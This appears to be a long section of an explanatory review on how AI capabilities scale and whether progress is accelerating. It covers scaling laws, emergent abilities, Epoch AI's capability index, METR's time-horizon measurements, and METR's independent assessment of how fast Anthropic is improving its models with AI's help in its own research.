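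Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real but that the model size at which they appear depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes training hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could add longer numbers than any in its training and one that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. The clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of error. They found the same split on MMLU after resetting part of a half-billion-parameter language model 80 times, while a model three times as large learned the task reliably. These models are small because training a large one 80 times would cost too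 much. Still, researchers usually train one model per size, so a published jump may partly reflect which cluster each model fell into by chance.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis that a model learns many separate skills, each suddenly and at its own time, and that together these gains look like steady improvement. In the paper's experiments, altering a handful of attention heads, the parts of a network that draw on earlier tokens, brought out a capability before it would have appeared in normal training. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such sudden gains are.

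The marking dispute matters less for public understanding than it might seem. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so they notice the results in the last column of the table. A user who tried the model in the third row and gave up would be surprised by the one in the fifth, even though the underlying error had fallen as predicted.

### Predicting test scores from compute

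A steady fall in loss does not reliably predict how performance on useful tasks will change, so new abilities can still come as a surprise. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, wavered, showed no trend or got worse. Small differences in how a task is set up can also change the trend. One question-answering task had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer options.

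In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) got much better results by predicting accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss. They found that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power law in compute, which gives the S-shaped curve that real scores often follow. They fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores on 12 tests for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

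This shows that forecasts of test scores can work under controlled conditions. The models shared a recipe and a data mix, and Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance when they fitted the curve. Their method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when a model scoring near chance will start to improve. A 6.7-fold increase in compute is also only about 14 months of growth at the frontier's recent pace. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if their size and design differ. Rival developers use different data, so an outsider can't apply the relation between loss and ability in one company's models to another's.

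### Sources of better performance besides compute

More training compute moves a model along the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Better algorithms or cleaner data lower the curve, so reaching the same loss takes less compute. Reinforcement learning after the main training rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and text-prediction loss is a poor measure of the result. Inference compute gives the model more steps or more attempts without changing its weights. Krajewski and colleagues found that success on programming problems rose predictably with the number of attempts, and rose faster for models with more training compute. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked, so the gain is useful in practice only where something can check the answers.

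A better way of using a model can also look like emergence. Bengio and colleagues mention that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, though increasing scale had not steadily improved their performance.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of these to measure. Bengio and colleagues cite a two- to sixfold fall in required compute per year, which compounds to between 4× and 36× over two years. In December 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team argued for a far higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A rate of 60× per year would compound to 3,600× over two years.

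Much of the spread among estimates comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and frontier developers have no stronger model to copy. A high estimate of catch-up progress can therefore be correct even if the frontier advances more slowly. Estimates also depend on whether researchers hold loss or test scores constant. Reinforcement learning can raise scores a great deal with little compute, so efficiency appears to improve faster when it is measured by scores. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques, as well as better algorithms, as algorithmic progress. It describes reasoning models as an improvement as large as the Transformer, the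 network design behind current language models, "at least on some benchmarks".

The size of an efficiency gain can depend on scale, as the switch to 20 training tokens per parameter shows. Before Chinchilla, developers trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. A model with 15 billion parameters was therefore already getting 20 tokens per parameter, and the new rule would have saved no compute. With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, the scaling formula shows that the saving grows for larger models. A model that followed the rule could have matched GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with about 1.6 times less compute. The factor is 2 for Gopher and about 3 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters. A researcher who tested the rule only on small models would have reported no gain. Growth in compute made the better method more valuable,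 and adding up separate shares for "compute" and "algorithms" is misleading when each raises the value of the other.

### Whether gains from reinforcement learning will slow

Some writers expect the recent gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to be a one-off, because developers initially spent little on them. Suppose a developer uses 99 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 100 to 109, and a second tenfold increase raises it to 199. A third raises it to 1,099, more than five times the previous total. The first hundredfold increase only about doubles total compute, but after that reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

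*METR Time Horizons* uses this reasoning to predict that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar forecast by attributing most of the recent gains to inference compute, though Ryan Greenblatt has published a reply. Gains from inference also require extra compute with every use, since a model that writes ten times as many steps needs roughly ten times the compute for each answer.

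One reader of the post thought the slowdown was already visible in the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In this reader's view, that length stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as reinforcement learning grew, and returned to its old slope after OpenAI's o3 model. The post's author replied that the 50% figures showed no such clear break, and waited for more models.

Even if the argument is right, the gains already made would remain. Two years of task length doubling every 3.5 months, rather than every 7, leaves models able to do tasks about ten times as long. That equals two extra years of progress at the old pace, and the post's author points out that developers achieved it without raising compute costs any faster than before. He takes this as a sign that progress depends less on compute than people had believed, since companies can discover methods that need only a fraction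 as much.

The disagreement is therefore about whether another such method will arrive before this one reaches its limit. The author expects a slowdown but says several things could prevent it, including better tools for models, progress on getting models to keep learning after release, and AI's help with research. The low-base argument doesn't rule out any of these. It is sound for a single method, because no part of a budget can grow faster than the whole for long. But it is weak on timing, because developers don't publish how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit is.

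### Why steady compute growth does not imply acceleration

At 5× a year, training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. By the fitted formula, the loss above E then shrinks by about a quarter each year. This decline is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and slows over time on an ordinary one, so steady growth in training compute does not make the error fall at an accelerating rate on either scale.

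Test scores can still accelerate for a while. In the table of ten-token answers, the share of complete answers rises by 7 points, then 21, then 25, while the loss simply halves each time. One more halving would bring the share to 73%, a gain of only 19 points, and gains would keep shrinking as the score approached 100%. Under this theory, we should therefore expect occasional bursts of progress on a single test even when the underlying improvement isn't accelerating.

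A lasting speed-up across many tests, such as the one Epoch AI reports has occurred since 2024, is harder to derive from the scaling laws. They predict pre-training loss, which does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so they cannot be used to calculate how much these contributed.

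## Test scores over time and whether they show acceleration

A sudden improvement on a single test can come mostly from how the test is scored, so showing that AI progress in general has sped up requires a measure that covers many tests or tasks over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon are meant to do this. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, but how much faster depends on the start date and the scale, and most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics.

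### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

Epoch AI estimates that most AI tests tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Tracking progress over a longer period therefore requires linking old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

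The method estimates three kinds of quantity at once: the capability C of each model, the difficulty D of each test, and the slope α of each test, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. When the same models take both an old test and a new one, their scores link the two tests by showing how much harder the new one is.

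Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. But equal steps multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. These odds are the share of marks the model should win divided by the share it should lose, which the formula gives as e^(α(C − D)). Every 5 points multiplies them by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. The ECI therefore works like a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on it already represents exponential growth in the odds of success.

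On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. It had previously measured uncertainty by resampling the data and refitting. The new Bayesian method gives a probability distribution for each AI model's capability, and Epoch AI reports the mean and the middle 90% of that distribution. The method also allows some tests to be noisier than others. It uses only test scores, not release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed to set the scale, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The trend studies discussed below came before the change and use the older scores.

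### How METR measures tasks in human time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and work in steps, then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

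A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chances on individual tasks vary. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer.

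In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The new tasks changed some results substantially. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Time horizons generally fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper.

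### Eight curves tested on later results

Epoch AI's April 2026 study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2. The mathematics tests range from competition problems to FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for which Epoch AI keeps its own scores. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

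| Curve | Rate of progress it describes |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Constant for reasoning models and constant for others, on two separate lines |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant, with one possible change |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises at a pace set by a fitted exponent |
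| Exponential | Rises by a growing amount each year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

A flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on results that hadn't been used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of all later models. It then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

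Epoch AI also ran the analysis on four versions of the data, including one with only models that had set a record on release and another with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same for all four. To test how robust each top-ranked curve was, Epoch AI removed single results or short stretches of data and checked whether a different curve then ranked first. It describes this check as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

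Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Across the three, the best fit used separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves also fit individual measures well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

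Epoch AI knew when reasoning models had arrived before it included the reasoning split in its list. Testing on later data shows when a curve follows past noise too closely, but it can't remove the advantage of choosing the curve's shape after seeing the whole history. The three measures also overlap, because the ECI includes mathematics and programming tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate measures would be.

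WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its scores best. One possible reason is that it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Another is that it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change of pace.

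The exception is consistent with Epoch AI's caution that its findings may not extend to every kind of task. Developers have worked to improve models at programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning can reward the correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check, such as judging whether a business plan is sound.

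### A step up in 2024 and a steady pace since

Among the curves that did well in the April study, the reasoning split implies that progress sped up once and will continue at a constant pace, while a quadratic or exponential curve implies that it will keep getting faster. Results since late 2024 look more like a single speedup.

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the day of the o1 releases, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the trend line for other models was at about 132.6. This difference equals around nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' pace.

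The reasoning line has stayed close to straight. The best score rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both rates are about 15 points a year, slightly above the fitted rate because they use only the end points. If progress had kept accelerating, the later period should have been faster. However, Claude Fable 5's 90% interval, from 159.3 to 165.8, is consistent with a later rate of 11 to 19 points a year, so the rate could have changed moderately without showing in these scores. The line also covers only released models, and developers may have stronger ones in-house.

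In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the rise from about 8 to 15 points a year appears to have come before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI fitted two straight segments to 17 record-setting models and dated the change in slope to 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two segments beat a single line in 80–90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters.

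The early date is probably a result of the method, which required the two segments to meet and so could show a bend but not a jump. The two lines from the September study, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024. A sudden step in September 2024, followed by faster progress, would therefore look like a bend several months earlier. The two analyses can describe the same event, though neither can prove that reasoning models caused all of it.

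### How the start date changes METR's doubling time

METR's January 2026 figures show a much larger speed-up if the series starts late. The last column below applies each rate to the 320-minute horizon METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model.

| Start of series | Doubling time | Growth per year | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon after one more year at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 19 hours |
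| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | 93 hours |

Steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the fall in doubling time from 196.5 to 88.6 days is a sign of acceleration even on a logarithmic scale. But series that start later include fewer models, so a few unusual results can change the slope considerably. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days in the series from 2023, and METR gives no interval for the series from 2024.

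The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The "10x a year" in *METR Time Horizons* matches the 109-day figure, since doubling every 88.6 days would mean 17× a year. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The January doubling times are therefore probably a little too short.

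METR's original analysis, which covered models up to March 2025, found that exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. Adding later models has not settled which curve is right. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the results on individual tasks with a Bayesian version of item response theory, and finds that four growth curves fit equally well, including steady exponential growth and a faster, quadratic path.

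The two forecasts differ considerably. The 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work runs from June 2031 to October 2033 under exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 under the quadratic path.

The reanalysis conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that METR's horizons show strong evidence of acceleration. One likely reason is that Epoch AI treated each model's published horizon as a single data point, while the reanalysis worked from the underlying tasks, which involve more uncertainty. METR's series alone is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than its falling doubling times suggest.

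### The same progress on two scales

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days. The table starts from an invented model with an ECI of 136 and a ten-minute horizon.

| Year | ECI | Gain in points | Time horizon | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | | 10 minutes | |
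| 1 | 150 | 14 | 70 minutes | 60 |
| 2 | 164 | 14 | 8 hours | 415 |
| 3 | 178 | 14 | 56 hours | 2,890 |

The ECI rises by the same number of points each year, while the horizon grows sevenfold, enough to take AI from ten-minute tasks to eight-hour ones in two years. People can reasonably call this progress steady based on the ECI or accelerating based on the horizon.

The number of ECI points that corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon is also uncertain. The ECI rose about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The horizon doubled 4.7 times between those models on METR's older tasks, or once per 5.1 points, and 5.9 times on the newer tasks, or once per 4.0 points. Using the newer tasks' figure, the same ECI growth of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 104 days. If the number of points per doubling changes over time, steady ECI growth would not mean a steady doubling time.

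Epoch AI considers the ECI scale linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive at any level, but warns that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. An increase in the ECI's slope, like the one in 2024, shows that progress on these tests sped up as measured on that scale, but not that the models' usefulness to an employer, for example, sped up by the same factor.

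### Tests that have become too easy

The item response formula shows why a saturated test carries little information. On a test with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, an improvement in a model's ECI from 143 to 148 should raise its score by about 26 percentage points, but an improvement from 160 to 165 should add only about 3, which noise or a few faulty questions could hide. Adding harder tests solves the problem only until models saturate those tests too.

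When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software that presents the task and manages what the model remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports results on a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both results date from the same day, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness rather than from progress over time. Anyone comparing scores from two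 dates has to check that the harness stayed the same.

METR has a similar problem with long tasks. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that it needed to build much longer ones. If an agent succeeds at nearly all the tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which success falls to 50%. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's estimate already ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

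METR warned on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. All three projections for late 2026 in the doubling-time table are above 16 hours, so those tasks can't show which of the three rates has continued, even though the projections differ by a factor of almost five.

### Success half the time and success four times in five

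A model that fails half the time may be useful to a programmer who can check the result quickly, but not to someone who needs to rely on it. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon. If a model's odds halve whenever tasks become twice as long, its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the odds fall more slowly as tasks lengthen, the 80% horizon is an even smaller fraction of the 50% horizon.

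Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens every model's time horizon but doesn't necessarily change the doubling time. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the choice of threshold has little effect on the case for acceleration. It matters much more for claims about what AI can reliably do today.

The 80% figures may also be less reliable than the 50% ones. According to the reanalysis of METR's tasks, the 80% figures are wrong by about a factor of ten. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, since even a flawless agent would appear to fail them.

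### Training aimed at the tests

Developers can raise test scores by training models for the kinds of questions the tests contain. Epoch AI says the ECI may overestimate some models for this reason, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to reduce a different bias, developers' selective reporting of good results, but these steps don't help when a model has learned the style of a test too well.

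Inflated scores create false acceleration only if the inflation grows over time. If targeted training added 3 points to every model's ECI, the trend line would move up but its slope would stay the same. Inflation could have grown from 2024, when developers began to use more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 is consistent with growing inflation, but also with real gains in skills that WeirdML V2 doesn't test.

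In follow-up work, METR found that task length also grew exponentially in other fields, though at very different levels, so the growth isn't peculiar to its own tasks. But METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, and agents did worse on messier ones. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic checks, since a colleague may still reject code that passes every automatic test.

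In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two at the top of the ECI, so a high index score doesn't guarantee acceptable work. To find out whether performance on real work is accelerating, Epoch AI would need to give the same tasks to successive generations of models.

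## An outside review of one developer's rate of progress

Public test scores cover only the models that developers choose to release, and outsiders have had little data on closed models' training compute since early 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an inside view of model performance and training compute at one company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

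### Eleven weeks of access

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and the company's spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but the interviews did not cover the most sensitive subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data altogether.

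METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. In exchange for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore get METR's main conclusions but only some of the reasons for them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

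### The estimate and how far it moves

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. In the past year, they rose about as much as in the two years before that.

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card, the technical document released with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

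| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the tests | | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 | 1.3–3 |

The 95% interval lies above 1, so noise in the scores probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up. But that interval reflects only one method of analysis. Other methods give estimates as low as 1.1, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

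METR gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent pace look faster than it is. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, in which case adding the rivals could distort the comparison. Which explanation is right matters because a developer makes about 17 months of progress in a year at 1.4 times its old pace and about 23 months at 1.9 times.

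METR limits its claim to "well-specified tasks", meaning those that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a figure of about two, but the team did not fully agree.

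### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

METR had reason to expect no large acceleration, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder and past progress had depended on growing compute. A lasting speed-up would therefore need some other input to grow a great deal. After seeing the internal records, METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Its best guess is that the other input is AI's own contribution to research, which it thinks explains perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that share means AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without it Anthropic would be moving at around 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls the share very uncertain and believes other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

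Outsiders had been unable to settle the question about compute. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered the possibility that Anthropic had used more compute than the trend would suggest. Leaked information described a new tier of models, larger than the company's Opus line. If extra compute explained the jump, progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. The blog could not check this explanation because it found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. METR had the records and, based on them, rejected faster compute growth as the cause.

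This is the most direct evidence so far that AI capability can accelerate while growth in training compute does not. Compute still matters, because training compute can supply its usual share of progress while growing at an unchanged rate. AI agents also use inference compute when they write code or analyse experiments. Part of the speed-up may therefore come from computing power that Anthropic uses for its own research, which would not appear in a chart of training runs.

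### What outsiders miss when models stay unreleased

METR's data included three recent internal models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that including these models makes it much harder to defend the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, which is a reasonable reading of the released models alone. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) The estimate rose only from 1.7 to 1.9, though, which is a small change compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

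Delays before release can also hide part of an acceleration. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 20 points a year afterwards. If the developer always releases its models two months after training, outsiders see the same doubling two months late. If the delay instead grows from two months to five over the following year, outsiders see only nine months of internal progress in those 12 months, or 15 points, and calculate a speed-up of 1.5 times instead of 2. A developer that holds back its strongest models for longer safety checks would produce this pattern without intending to mislead anyone.

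Anthropic's rate of progress surprised even specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Studies of public understanding often compare the public with specialists, but specialists outside the companies can be behind too. In that case, a survey could find the public catching up with the experts while both fall further behind what developers know.

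### Anthropic's measures of its own research

Anthropic publishes several measures of how much AI speeds up its work, but none directly measures the speed of research. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because a count of lines ignores quality.

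Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the eightfold rise in code still implies a large gain in research output. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and found in all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. For example, if a formula multiplies the inputs to research together and gives coding a weight of one third, an eightfold rise in code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. With a weight of one half, the result is about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the estimate falls if the new code is wordier or less useful than the old.

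Other measures track how well the models perform on Anthropic's own tasks. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much faster each new model can make training code run, and the speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 to about 52x with Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware points out that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after it filed to go public.

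*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes metrics that Anthropic added in September. By the company's count, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Rating error alone is unlikely to explain so steep a rise, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. The share could rise even if Claude did the work no faster than people had.

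The largest figures come from informal staff polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Employees who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and framing, and because well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. One reason for that doubt is METR's own trial, in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI even though it slowed them down.

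### How large a gain in labour a doubling would need

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast.

Cotra's argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress. For the total to double from 1 to 2 while training compute still supplies 0.5, better methods have to supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods had supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Her estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the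 size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

Better methods depend in turn on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to increase 4 to 9 times to make discovery 2 to 3 times faster. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months the necessary gain in labour may be about tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day.

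Cotra notes that this is close to the staff's own figure of 12. But the answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. The range of 4 to 9 becomes roughly 3 to 5 if labour has a weight of two thirds, and 8 to 27 if it has a weight of one third. Both Cotra's result and the staff's estimate are rough enough that they could agree by chance.

Others have doubted gains of this size. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a suggestion that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Taken literally, this means that AI helps the company as much as if its technical employees did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The author thought this very unlikely and wrote that believing it would mean expecting much faster AI progress.

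Cotra also warns that the speed-up could compound, since better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. METR found no obvious limit in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. Cotra's own argument also gives a reason for caution, because a one-time tenfold gain in labour will eventually fail to sustain even the doubled pace if discoveries keep getting harder.

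### Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold

The dispute over the size of the speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI automation, rather than extra compute, could plausibly explain the increase.

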